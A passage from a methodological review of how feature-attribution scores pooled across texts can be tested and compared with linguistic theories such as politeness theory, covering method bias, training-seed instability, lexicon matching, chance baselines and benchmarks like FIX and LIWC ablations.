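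None of these studies can show whether a statement is true of the classifier, because nobody knows the true rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by training 720 language models to follow known rules. Each model made a yes-or-no decision from ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and its rule used between one and four of them. One language model examined ten decisions and wrote a rule in plain English, and a second applied that rule to 90 new cases.

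| Pieces of information in the true rule | Correct predictions, from ten decisions alone | Correct predictions, with attribution scores added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

The scores in the last column come from the best method they tested, which uses gradients. With four pieces of information, the predictions were hardly better than always giving the more common answer. But the scores did help to identify the right information, raising the F1 for naming it from 34% to 57%. Zhong and colleagues explain that finding out which features matter takes much less evidence than finding the exact thresholds at which they change the decision. A statement that fails to predict decisions may therefore still name the right cues, so it makes sense to test separately which cues matter and how they combine.

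The study also shows that held-out predictions can expose a convincing but false account. Some models had learned to give true reasons for their decisions and others to give false ones. Adding the true reasons raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. Adding the false ones didn't help; accuracy went from 75.0% to 73.1%.

### A procedure to follow

Someone who has found "thanks" near the top of a pooled ranking could test it like this:

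1. **Write a rule.** For example, "thanks" scores at least 0.05 towards "polite". For a statement in ordinary language, write a question that a person or a language model can answer about each text.
2. **Set some texts aside before looking at any scores.** Split the data by text and not by word, and keep texts by the same writer together.
3. **Adjust the rule on the remaining texts.** Keep a list of everything you try, including the rules you drop.
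4. **Freeze the rule and test it once on the texts you set aside.** Report coverage, validity and sharpness, compare validity with 1 − sharpness, and give a confidence interval. If you test many rules, correct for that.
5. **Read the exceptions.** If "thanks" scores negatively in sarcastic requests, that suggests a new rule, which needs new texts for its own test.
6. **Predict some decisions.** Remove "thanks" from some texts and add it to others, after writing down which way the probability should move. Compare the results with random edits of the same size, and include texts that the classifier gets wrong.

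If the rule fits the scores but can't predict the effects of the edits, the scores may be unfaithful, or the edited texts may be too unnatural for a fair test. Replacing "thanks" with another word that fits the sentence, instead of deleting it, helps tell these two explanations apart.

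## Do pooled scores describe the classifier, or the method and the training run?

A rule can fit the scores from 10,000 texts and still be wrong about the classifier, because an explanation method may make the same mistake in every text. A simple formula separates the two kinds of error:

score = true effect + method bias + noise

The true effect is how much the word moves the classifier's output. The bias is an amount that the method adds to that word's score every time, and the noise varies from text to text. Averaging the scores from n texts shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n but does not change the bias.

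Suppose "thanks" has a true effect of 0.02, while the full stop has none but gets an extra 0.03 from the method. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20, the averages will usually fall in these ranges (the numbers are invented):

| | True effect | Bias | 95% range, 25 texts | 95% range, 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.02 | 0 | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0.016 to 0.024 |
| full stop | 0 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.026 to 0.034 |

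With 25 texts, the ranges overlap too much for anyone to trust the ranking. With 10,000, the full stop ranks above "thanks" almost every time, so the ranking looks certain even though it is wrong.

### Bias towards particular words and positions

In their study of syntactic spans, Kamp and colleagues compared the words that six methods picked out for a classifier that judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. For three of the methods, including integrated gradients, about 10% of the tokens ranked in the top four were punctuation. Nearly every text consisted of two sentences with a full stop each, so punctuation could hardly have helped the classifier.

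The methods also treated noun phrases differently. In a sample of phrases like "the ships", the plain gradient almost always picked the noun. In nearly half of those cases, a variant that multiplies the gradient by the input picked "the". Pooling would preserve this difference, so "the" would rank much higher with the variant than with the plain gradient, even for the same classifier and texts.

Much of the higher agreement on spans probably arises because methods are more likely to agree on spans than on tokens by chance. On a scale where 0.5 is complete disagreement, pairs of methods averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. Random choices would give 0.54 and 0.57 if every method selected four tokens per text, but some selected more. Shuffling each method's own scores gave higher chance levels of 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 for spans.

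In a later experiment, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should put its top score in each of the 20 positions about equally often. The paper measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient's departure was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. For integrated gradients, the departures were 0.11 and 0.16. Since both methods explained the same classifiers, the difference must come from the methods.

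The bias also depended on the model. ModernBERT generally had less bias towards positions than BERT but more towards particular tokens, so no single correction would work for both. Two common tests of faithfulness measure how the output changes when only the top token is removed or kept. Both gave results near zero for every method, so they did not reveal the bias.

The most striking evidence comes from *Feature salience*, which trained networks to tell images of cats from images of dogs in three settings. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first setting, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained in the first setting used the watermark, since their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, when it stopped being informative. But the attribution scores hardly reflected this. Whether a test image had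 a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of the watermark's area, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than equally common in both classes, explained 2% to 3%.

The explanation methods gave watermarks the most importance in networks trained without them. This may partly reflect how the networks behaved, since watermarks lowered their performance a little. But three of the five methods were responding largely to brightness. Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, made these methods give the watermark less importance than the same area without it in most settings.

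The experiments covered one type of image network and no text, so the percentages don't carry over to text classifiers, though the mechanism might. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the distance between the input and the baseline, which favors bright pixels when the baseline is black. It does the same with the numbers that represent a word, so it could also favor words whose numbers are far from the baseline.

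### Suppressor features

A word can also get a correct score and still mislead. Suppose a politeness classifier relies on how often the writer says thanks, but some phones add the footer "Thanks! Sent from my phone". Polite and impolite people use these phones equally often. The best classifier has to subtract the footers:

thanks from the writer = all thanks − footers

"Phone" therefore gets a negative score and could appear on a list of impolite words, although it is equally common in both classes. Such a feature is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. If X₁ = Y − X₂, and X₂ is independent of the target Y, the best model is X₁ + X₂, which weights both features equally. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model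 may need age to tell whether a reading is unusual.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores for a simple linear model and shows that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give suppressors nonzero scores. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods can't reliably support scientific discovery or checks of models against expert knowledge.

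They are right about anyone who takes the ranking as a list of what predicts politeness. But the score for "phone" correctly describes the classifier, because removing the word does change the output. In the formula above, the score is part of the true effect, not the bias, so a removal test would confirm it and a more faithful method would also report it.

Counting how often each word occurs in each class helps to find suppressors. A word with a strong score that is equally common in both classes may be a suppressor. It may instead have two opposite uses, like "could", but then its scores would have different signs in different texts.

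### Broken texts and fluent ones

Classifiers can be unreliable on texts with words missing. Molnar and colleagues warn that a global summary makes this worse if it weights outputs for unrealistic inputs as heavily as outputs for realistic ones.

Removing some kinds of words from a text does more damage than removing others. "Could you add a source?" is ungrammatical without "add", while most requests are still grammatical without "please". If a classifier happens to treat ungrammatical sentences as impolite, removing almost any verb will lower the probability of "polite". Verbs will then get positive scores in many texts, and pooling will make this look like a firm finding about verbs.

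LIME-LLM, the version of LIME that fills the gaps with fluent text, is meant to solve this problem. For each explanation, a large language model writes 20 versions of the text, keeping some words and replacing others. It is instructed to preserve the predicted class in half of them and to push the text towards a different class in the other half. A regression then produces the scores, as in LIME.

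The versions are fluent, but the replacement words also affect the classifier's output. If "Could you please add a source?" becomes "Could you immediately add a source?", the probability of "polite" falls partly because "please" is gone and partly because "immediately" sounds rude. The regression attributes the whole fall to "please". The program also tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The language model's associations with politeness can therefore affect the scores. If annotators make the same associations, the scores will match their markings better, whether or not the classifier makes them too.

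Mihaila and colleagues compared the scores with such markings. The measure is roughly the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5:

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

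LIME-LLM came first on all three tasks, but the results for plain LIME are odd. If broken texts only added noise, LIME would score about 0.5. It scored 0.255, so its ranking was closer to backwards than to correct. Reversing it would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. Something systematic went wrong, perhaps in how the comparison handled the signs of the scores, so the gap between the two methods is weak evidence about the value of fluent text.

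The choice of language model also mattered. For the same classifier, the result for film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. LIME-LLM replaces one source of bias with another, and nobody has shown that the new one is smaller.

### Equally accurate classifiers, different cues

Even a perfect explanation method would describe only one classifier. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, so a second run on the same data produces a different classifier. If "could" and "please" usually appear together, one run might rely mostly on "could" and the next mostly on "please", with the same accuracy. Pooling explanations of more texts from one run doesn't show how much runs differ. An auditor of a spam filter already in use only needs to understand that classifier, but a linguist who wants to know what can be learned from the data needs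 more than one run.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 classifiers for each task. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, and kept classifiers whose accuracy did not differ significantly. Their explanation method always gives the same result for the same classifier, so any variation came from training. For each text, they measured

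stability = average over k of corr(explanation from classifier k, average explanation from the others)

Explanations were less stable for French press articles than for abstracts in mathematics and astrophysics. The classifiers sorted the articles into news and opinion with about 96% accuracy, while accuracy on the abstracts was 99.8%. Loncour and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the texts also differed in length and language. If they are right, explanations are also likely to be less stable for politeness and deception, since their cues are often subtle.

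### Keeping only stable keywords

Researchers at the University of Turku built a pooling method around this problem. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, introduced it, and Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, tested it in more detail. They used 38,760 English web texts in eight registers, or kinds of text, such as opinion, how-to and song lyrics. The 2022 version works like this:

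1. Split the texts at random, with two thirds for training and one third for validation, and train a classifier.
2. Apply integrated gradients to the validation texts that the classifier gets right. Rescale the scores within each text, and give a word that consists of several pieces the highest score among them.
3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text, and average each word's scores for each register.
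4. Repeat all this 100 times, with a new split and a new final layer each time.
5. Keep the words that were selected in more than 70 of the 100 runs, drop very rare ones, and rank the rest by average score.

The filter greatly changes which words rank highest. Before filtering, the top ten words for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears". Nine of the ten had been selected in only one run, and the tenth in three. The highest-ranked word to pass the filter was "abstract", which ranked 45th and was selected in 98 runs. To collect 100 stable words for a register, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. Someone who trained one classifier and published its top ten words could easily have based a theory on words that other runs rarely select.

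Many of the words that passed make sense. In the 2021 results, they included "recipe", "tips" and "ingredients" for how-to pages and "question", "forum" and "answer" for discussions. No word passed for the spoken register, where the classifiers did badly and their results varied widely. A support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier, was nearly as accurate overall, with an F1 of 65% compared with 68%. Its top 100 words were also more stable, selected in 92% of runs on average compared with 74%. A simple classifier may be the better one to study when it does almost as well.

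Each run changed both the data split and the training, so either could cause instability. A word that occurs in five texts would be missing from the validation set in about 13 of 100 runs, no matter how consistently the classifiers used it, so the filter is more likely to remove rare words.

A stable word isn't necessarily a meaningful one, either. "Psalms" was selected in 94 of the 100 runs and headed the 2021 list for opinion, and "kardashians" made the list for narrative. All 100 runs drew on the same collection of web pages and used the same explanation method, so peculiarities of the collection or biases of the method could affect the results of every split.

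Loncour and colleagues show how this can happen. They trained classifiers on ten-word sentences that contained the name "John" in one class and a random word in its place in the other. No word was distinctive of the second class, but its explanations still had a stability of about 0.7, compared with about zero for random scores. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence, and near the replaced word, tended to score higher. Similarly, if a classifier recognises impolite requests mainly by the absence of "please" and "thanks", the list of impolite words might be stable but meaningless.

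### Rankings on which all good models agree

Averaging over runs can also hide disagreement between them. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five neural networks on artificial data in which features 1 and 2 played exactly the same role. On one input, four networks gave feature 2 more importance and one gave feature 1 more. The average ranked feature 2 higher. But the network that favored feature 1 was the second most accurate of the five, so there was no good reason to discount its ranking.

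Their solution is to keep only the comparisons on which all good models agree. They choose a largest acceptable error ε and define

R(ε) = all models of a given type whose error on the data is at most ε

Feature i ranks above feature j only if it is more important in every model in R(ε). If the models disagree, neither ranks above the other. The result is called a partial order. In the example, features 1 and 2 both rank above feature 3, which ranks above feature 4, but features 1 and 2 are not ranked against each other. Laberge and colleagues proved that every comparison in the partial order also holds in the rankings that two existing averaging methods produce, so it only removes doubtful comparisons from those rankings.

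A partial order suits a linguist who wants to know whether "thanks" really matters more than "please", because it can leave the two words unranked when models disagree. The method works for additive models, random forests and one other type, but not for the neural networks that most text classifiers use. For those, a researcher could apply the same rule to a few dozen retrained classifiers. This would miss some disagreements, because a sample doesn't contain every good model. It would also leave many words unranked, because one unusual run is enough to remove a comparison.

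### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

**It helps to use several explanation methods.** In the random-label experiments of Kamp and colleagues, the method that differed most from the others in the positions of its top scores was also the most biased in all six combinations of dataset and model. When methods were compared by which tokens they scored highest, this held in four of the six. A method that differs sharply from the rest therefore deserves suspicion. Agreement is weaker evidence that methods are unbiased, because similar methods share biases, so it is best to combine methods that represent a missing word in different ways.

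A study should train several classifiers with different seeds and report how much each word's average varies between runs. Its uncertainty estimates should count runs, not texts, because ten classifiers explained on 10,000 texts each provide only ten observations of what training produces, not 100,000.

One test is to assign the labels to the texts at random, retrain the classifier, and pool its explanations of new texts in the same way. Words that still rank near the top owe their position to something other than the labels' meaning. The test needs several shuffles, because a single classifier may have picked up chance patterns that its explanations correctly report. Ranks are a better basis for comparison than raw scores, since a classifier that has learned little usually gives probabilities close to 50%, which leaves less to divide among the words. The words should be ranked by absolute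 score, because a word's direction can change from one shuffle to the next.

One way to test explanations is to plant a cue that they should find. When Loncour and colleagues used "John" in one class and "James" in the other, the explanations gave a high score only to the name, which is reassuring, but the test was very easy. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) is harder. It uses 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in words such as "she" and "he", and measures how much of the total score falls on those words. When only the words for the grammatical subject changed, most methods put less than a quarter of the score on them, although the trained versions of BERT were right at least 90% of the time. Integrated gradients did best.

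The poor results may be due partly to BERT, not just to the methods. It had learned associations between gender and other words before this training, so some of those words may really have affected its output. A small network trained only on these sentences generally gave better results.

The watermark experiment suggests making the test more informative by planting two cues. A researcher could add one made-up word to 80% of the polite training texts and 20% of the impolite ones, and another to half of each. They could then check that the classifier uses the first word by testing whether its accuracy falls on texts where that word is equally common in both classes. If accuracy falls but the two words rank about equally high, the ranking reflects how unusual a word is, not what the classifier learned from it. A made-up word is easier to find than most real cues, so the test is worth repeating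 with a common word or a two-word phrase.

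## What would count as agreement between learned cues and a theory?

Comparing a classifier's learned cues with a theory tests the theory only if some results would count against it and the researcher decides which ones before seeing the cues. Suppose the top 50 words of a politeness classifier include "thanks", "sorry" and "appreciate", and the ranking has held up across several training runs and explanation methods. These words fit politeness theory, which counts thanks and apologies among the markers of politeness. But almost any list of 50 words has a few that fit a theory, and someone who looks for matches after seeing the list can usually explain away the rest. For example, they could call "sorry" an apology if it pushes towards "polite" and the start of a refusal ("Sorry, but no") if it pushes towards "impolite".

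### Writing down the predictions

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argue that NLP researchers should preregister their work, as many in medicine and psychology do, by stating before they start what they plan to do and what they expect to find. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that the plan is publicly time-stamped and that researchers report any departures from it. For a comparison with theory, the plan should specify the categories of cues, the explanation method, the pooling formula, the length of the list and the measure of agreement.

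Each prediction also needs a direction. *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which depression correlated at 0.19 with first-person pronouns, 0.12 with negative emotion words and −0.21 with positive emotion words. A classifier that treats "happy" as strong evidence of depression uses a category the theory names but contradicts the theory's prediction. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so an accurate classifier must also use other cues, and we should not expect the theory to explain most of its ranking.

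### A lexicon that doesn't depend on the labels

The next step is to turn the predictions into a list of words. Psychologists often use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to each category. It has over 100 built-in dictionaries, according to LIWC's *How It Works*. The "affiliation" dictionary, for example, has over 350 entries, including "community" and "together". For politeness, *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) introduced PoliteLex, which has English and Mandarin versions based on politeness theory and knowledge of the two cultures.

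The lexicon must not come from the labels that the classifier was trained on. If a researcher picks the 100 words most strongly correlated with politeness ratings, a classifier trained on those ratings will use many of them, whatever the theory predicts. Even a single entry can have this problem. PoliteLex has one entry for "please" anywhere and another for "please" at the start of a text, much like the contrast in the Wikipedia politeness ratings. If a classifier trained on those ratings treats the two positions differently, it has only reproduced a known pattern in its training data.

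Theory can also influence what the classifier learns. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues gave their classifier markers from politeness theory as input, so its reliance on them would be less surprising than if it had seen only the text. *StyLEx* (2022) trained a classifier on 500 sentences in which people had marked the words that conveyed a style. The classifier's explanations matched existing lexicons better than integrated gradients did. Training on marked words is a good way to get explanations that people understand, but it can't show which cues a classifier would find without them.

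### Matching phrases to categories

A lexicon misses phrases that nobody thought to list, such as "when you get a chance". People have to match these to the theory's categories, and they should not know the scores when they do. One way is to shuffle the top phrases together with equally common phrases from further down the ranking, then have two coders assign each to a category or to "none". The coders need to see each phrase in a few sentences, because "you could" can be a suggestion or a reproach. Those sentences should come from both classes, or they will reveal the classifier's answer.

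The whole list can also be tested. *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* (2015) suggests shuffling the labels, making fake phrase lists from the shuffled data, and checking whether people can pick out the real list. If a linguist who knows only the theory has to find the real list among 19 fakes, the chance of picking it by guessing is 5%.

### Counting failures as well as hits

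A fair report covers every prediction, and also the cues that nobody predicted:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Hit | "Thanks" ranks high and pushes towards "polite", as predicted |
| Wrong direction | "Sorry" ranks high but pushes towards "impolite" |
| Miss | "Grateful" is common, but the classifier hardly uses it |
| Untestable | "Much obliged" occurs only twice |
| Unpredicted | "Source" ranks high but fits no category |

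The simplest measure is overlap, which is the number of hits divided by either the length of the list or the number of lexicon words that could be tested. If 12 of the top 50 cues are hits and 100 lexicon words could be tested, overlap is 24% by the first measure and 12% by the second.

Rank correlation suits theories that predict which cues are stronger. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

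where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) used it to compare a sentiment classifier's scores with one annotator's labels on 30 examples. The correlation was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases, although the paper warns that the phrase results are hard to interpret. Most theories rank only a few broad categories, which makes this measure weak. Three categories can come in only six orders, so one random ranking in six would match perfectly.

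The third measure is a category's share of all the attribution:

share(c) = Σ |s(w, i)| for words in category c / Σ |s(w, i)| for all words

A category's share of the attribution should be compared with its share of the text. If words of gratitude make up 2% of the text and receive 14% of the attribution, their share of the attribution is seven times their share of the text. The attribution share also depends on the explanation method. Kamp and colleagues found that some methods, but not others, favoured much the same kinds of words as people did, so a classifier could seem to agree with a theory under one method and not another.

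These measures can give conflicting results. If a classifier relies on "please" and ignores every other marker, a large share of the attribution falls on the lexicon, but the classifier's learned cues barely overlap with it.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Suppose the classifier's vocabulary has 5,000 words, the lexicon has 100 of them, and the list has 50. A random list would contain 50 × 100 / 5,000 = 1 lexicon word on average, so a list with 12 would appear to have twelve times as many as expected by chance.

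But the list isn't a random sample. Most pooling formulas give higher scores to fairly common words, and lexicons also tend to contain common words, because experts think of those. Suppose the lexicon contains 10% of the words that are about as frequent as those on the list. Frequency alone would then produce 50 × 0.10 = 5 hits, and 12 is only 2.4 times as many.

| Baseline | Expected hits | Chance of 12 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
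|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 1 | less than one in a billion | 0.3% |
| Words of similar frequency | 5 | 0.3% | 57% |

(The probabilities assume each word on the list is an independent draw.) Twelve hits are still hard to attribute to chance. With five hits, the conclusion depends on the baseline. A researcher who ignored frequency would report a significant match with p = 0.003, even though five hits are no more than chance would produce once frequency is accounted for.

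To calculate a matched baseline, a program replaces each word on the list with a random word of similar frequency, counts the hits, and repeats this thousands of times. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) uses a similar baseline to test whether a model's groups of genes match known biological pathways. Its random groups match the real ones on how often the genes are detected and whether they are annotated. Stricter versions also match how many connections the genes have in biological networks.

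For politeness, matching on sentiment is also worth doing. A politeness lexicon contains many pleasant words, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise pleasant words would match many of its entries. Another check is to compare the learned cues with a sentiment lexicon of the same size. If it matches them as well as the politeness lexicon does, the agreement is not specific to politeness.

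Standard significance tests also produce false positives because words cluster in texts. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) compared Irish parliamentary debates from two decades, then shuffled the transcripts between them so that any remaining difference was due to chance. The usual word-by-word test still found far more distinctive words than it should have. One long debate about fishing can make "trawler" look typical of a whole decade. Tests should therefore shuffle whole texts, or move all of an author's texts together.

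### The FIX benchmark

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, developed a score for how well groups of words, pixels or measurements match what experts look for. For politeness, they used 22,800 snippets of conversation between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, along with a lexicon for each language. The average embedding of the words in a category (an embedding is a language model's list of numbers for a word) is that category's centre. A group of words g then gets the score

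align(g) = max over categories c of [ (1/|g|) Σ cos(embedding of w, centre of c) ]

where the sum runs over the words in the group and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. Each word in the text gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if there are none. The score for the text is the average over its words.

| How the words are grouped | Politeness score |
|---|---|
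| Whole text as one group | 0.607 |
| Sentences | 0.611 |
| Phrases between punctuation marks | 0.635 |
| Random groups | 0.648 |
| Clusters by topic | 0.668 |
| Groups of interacting words (Archipelago) | 0.677 |
| Single words | 0.685 |

Random groups score 0.648, so a method that reports 0.67 has achieved very little, although the number sounds high.

Jin and colleagues observe that single words seem to match expert knowledge best, but the formula guarantees that single words score at least as high as phrases and sentences. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to apologies and 0.5 to gratitude, and "thanks" has the reverse. Each word scores 0.9 with its best category when scored separately, but the two average 0.7 as a group because they have to share one category. Splitting a text into smaller groups that don't overlap can therefore never lower its score. The scores rise from the whole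 text to sentences, phrases and single words, and this order would appear with any lexicon.

The score also ignores direction, since the lexicon contains both polite and rude categories and a match with either counts. Some of the best matches are odd, such as the group "spellchecker", "vandalized", "little" and "slower" in an apology for a mistaken edit. Most importantly, the score measures only whether a group of words resembles a category in the lexicon. Testing whether a classifier relies on those words requires attribution scores or edits to the text.

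A successor, *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), scores explanations that language models write in ordinary language. It uses criteria developed with experts for seven tasks, including politeness and emotion. Another language model splits each explanation into claims and checks whether each claim is based on the input. It then groups the claims by criterion and rates how fully each group meets its criterion (1, 0.5 or 0). Each claim gets the highest rating among its groups, or zero if it is unfounded or fits no criterion, and the score is the average over all claims.

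Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.64 and 0.90 for politeness, depending on the model and the prompt. Across the seven tasks, these scores had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of the models' answers. This is not very surprising, because language models have probably been trained on plenty of research on politeness and can cite indirectness or apologies whether or not these affected the answer, so the score measures how plausible an explanation is.

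The criteria may also be circular. OpenAI's o3 model drafted them from a literature review, and the experts left about 90% unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people editing a finished list may also overlook what is missing from it. It would be safer for the experts to write their own list before seeing the model's.

### Comparing a classifier with people

Another option is to ask people which words gave them their impression of a text. Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, chose 500 texts and recruited 622 people in the United States. Three people judged each text for each of eight styles, including politeness, joy and offensiveness, and highlighted the words responsible. Each word was marked 1 if it was a cue towards the style, −1 if it was a cue against it and 0 otherwise, and its human score is the average of these marks. Hayati, Kang and Ungar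 then trained BERT classifiers for the same styles, scored the words with integrated gradients, and correlated the two sets of scores across the vocabulary.

The correlations were low, with the highest at 0.288 for joy and 0.273 for sentiment, though they were higher than those for a baseline that used only word counts. Agreement was better for frequent words. Limiting the comparison to them raised the correlation for offensiveness from 0.088 to 0.224. People and BERT both picked words like "lovely" and "delightful" for politeness. BERT also gave high scores to topic words that people did not highlight, such as "scenes" for politeness and "baseball" for joy.

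It would be wrong to conclude that BERT had mostly learned the wrong cues. The people agreed with each other on only 27.7% of words, compared with 73.2% of whole texts, and BERT's scores for rare words are noisy too. Noise lowers correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of classifier scores)

If both reliabilities were 0.5, even perfect agreement would give an observed correlation of only 0.5. A study like this should therefore report how well one group of people's highlights predict another's, which sets a realistic upper limit.

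Hayati and colleagues also tested both sets of words as simple classifiers, which assigned a text to a style if it contained any of the top words. The human words worked better for most styles, but BERT's worked better for impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear. So some cues that people don't highlight help predict the labels, at least in these datasets. Highlights also differ from a theory because they show which words people notice, while a linguist may predict that people respond to pronouns or word order without noticing them.

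### Does the content of the lexicon matter?

Extra features can change a classifier's results even if they are meaningless. A gain in accuracy from adding a lexicon's categories is therefore not enough to support the psychology behind them, although researchers sometimes treat it as support. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested this with five collections of recorded speech, two in English and three in Chinese, each with 52 to 275 participants. The participants had been classified as depressed or not by questionnaire or by clinicians.

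Yeh and colleagues started with classifiers that already used modern representations of the recordings. One setup combined speech and text features, and the other used WhiSPA, a speech model trained to capture meaning and psychological content. They added either the real LIWC percentages or one of three substitutes:

- **Rotated:** a mathematical transformation mixes the categories into new features. These keep nearly all the information, but none of them corresponds to a named category.
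- **Shuffled:** each participant gets someone else's complete LIWC profile.
- **Random:** each value is a random draw from the values of that category in the training data.

If the content of LIWC helps, the real percentages should beat the shuffled and random ones. As a check on the procedure, Yeh and colleagues repeated it with SBERT, a general text representation, in place of LIWC. The table shows how much better the classifiers did with the real features than with each alternative, measured by the average F1 for the two classes:

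| Alternative | LIWC, added to speech and text | LIWC, added to WhiSPA | SBERT, added to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.002 | −0.008 | 0.046 |
| Rotated | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Shuffled | 0.008 | −0.001 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.006 | −0.003 | 0.057 |

LIWC made almost no difference. In the first setup, the real LIWC percentages beat the shuffled ones in all five collections, which suggests they contain some information about the participants. But adding the real percentages gained only 0.002, so most of the 0.008 gap came from the shuffled ones making the classifier worse.

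Yeh and colleagues rightly warn that comparing real LIWC with its rotated version reflects how the classifiers handle different sets of features, and doesn't test the categories' meaning. Real LIWC beat the rotated version by an average of 0.024 in the WhiSPA setup, but that average depends heavily on one collection, where the gap was 0.084. Rotating SBERT also lowered the results, even though its features have no names.

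None of the differences was statistically significant after correction, but with five collections none could have been. The test calculates how often random signs would give such a consistent result, and five signs have 32 combinations, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. The study therefore can't rule out a small benefit. It also doesn't show that LIWC's categories are unrelated to depression, because the speech and text features may already contain the same information. Yeh and colleagues mostly failed to predict the LIWC percentages from those features, but they used only one simple method, so the features may still contain that information.

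They also measured how much the use of each category differed between participants with and without depression. This makes it possible to check the three predictions from the meta-analysis. The numbers are differences between the group averages, in standard deviations:

| Category | Predicted | English interviews | English interviews, extended set | Chinese speaking tasks | Chinese clinical recordings | Chinese consultations |
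|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | + | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Negative emotion | + | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Positive emotion | − | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.49 |

Twelve of the 15 results have the predicted sign, but several are close to zero. The clearest failure is positive emotion in the consultations, where the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.01, but only 14 of the 99 participants there did not have depression. The Chinese dictionary covered fewer of the words (72% to 83%, compared with 96% in English), which may partly explain the differences between languages.

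How researchers group words can change whether the results agree with a theory. Yeh and colleagues combined "I" and "we" into a self-focus category, which averaged −0.29 in the consultations, apparently the opposite of what the theory predicts. But "I" was at 0.02 and "we" at −0.59, so the negative average came entirely from "we". A prediction about "first-person pronouns" doesn't specify which of these results counts, so researchers should decide that before anyone sees the numbers.

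## What happened when learned cues were compared with theories?

Researchers have compared learned cues with theories about politeness, agency, reading difficulty and political speech. Most looked for matches after seeing the cues, so how strongly a match supports a theory depends heavily on where the labels came from. If the raters had studied the theory, or someone had built the training texts from its word lists, the cues were almost certain to match it.

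### Politeness

The best-known theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and revised it in 1987. It starts from "face", the public image that people want to protect. People want others to like and respect them, and they also want to be free from demands. A request goes against the second wish, and speakers can make up for this in two main ways. Positive politeness strengthens the relationship, for example with thanks, compliments or greetings. Negative politeness plays down the imposition, for example with apologies, hedges or indirect wording that makes it easy to refuse.

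Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues turned the theory into 20 strategies that a program can detect, and calculated the average rating of the Wikipedia requests that used each one. These are some of the results, on a scale where the average request scores zero and the standard deviation is 0.7:

| Strategy | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | I really appreciate that | 0.87 |
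| Deference | Nice work so far | 0.78 |
| "Could" or "would" | Could you | 0.47 |
| Apology | Sorry to bother you | 0.36 |
| Hedge | I suggest we start with | 0.14 |
| "Can" or "will" | Can you | 0.09 |
| Direct question | What is your native language? | −0.27 |
| Insisting on facts | In fact you did | −0.38 |

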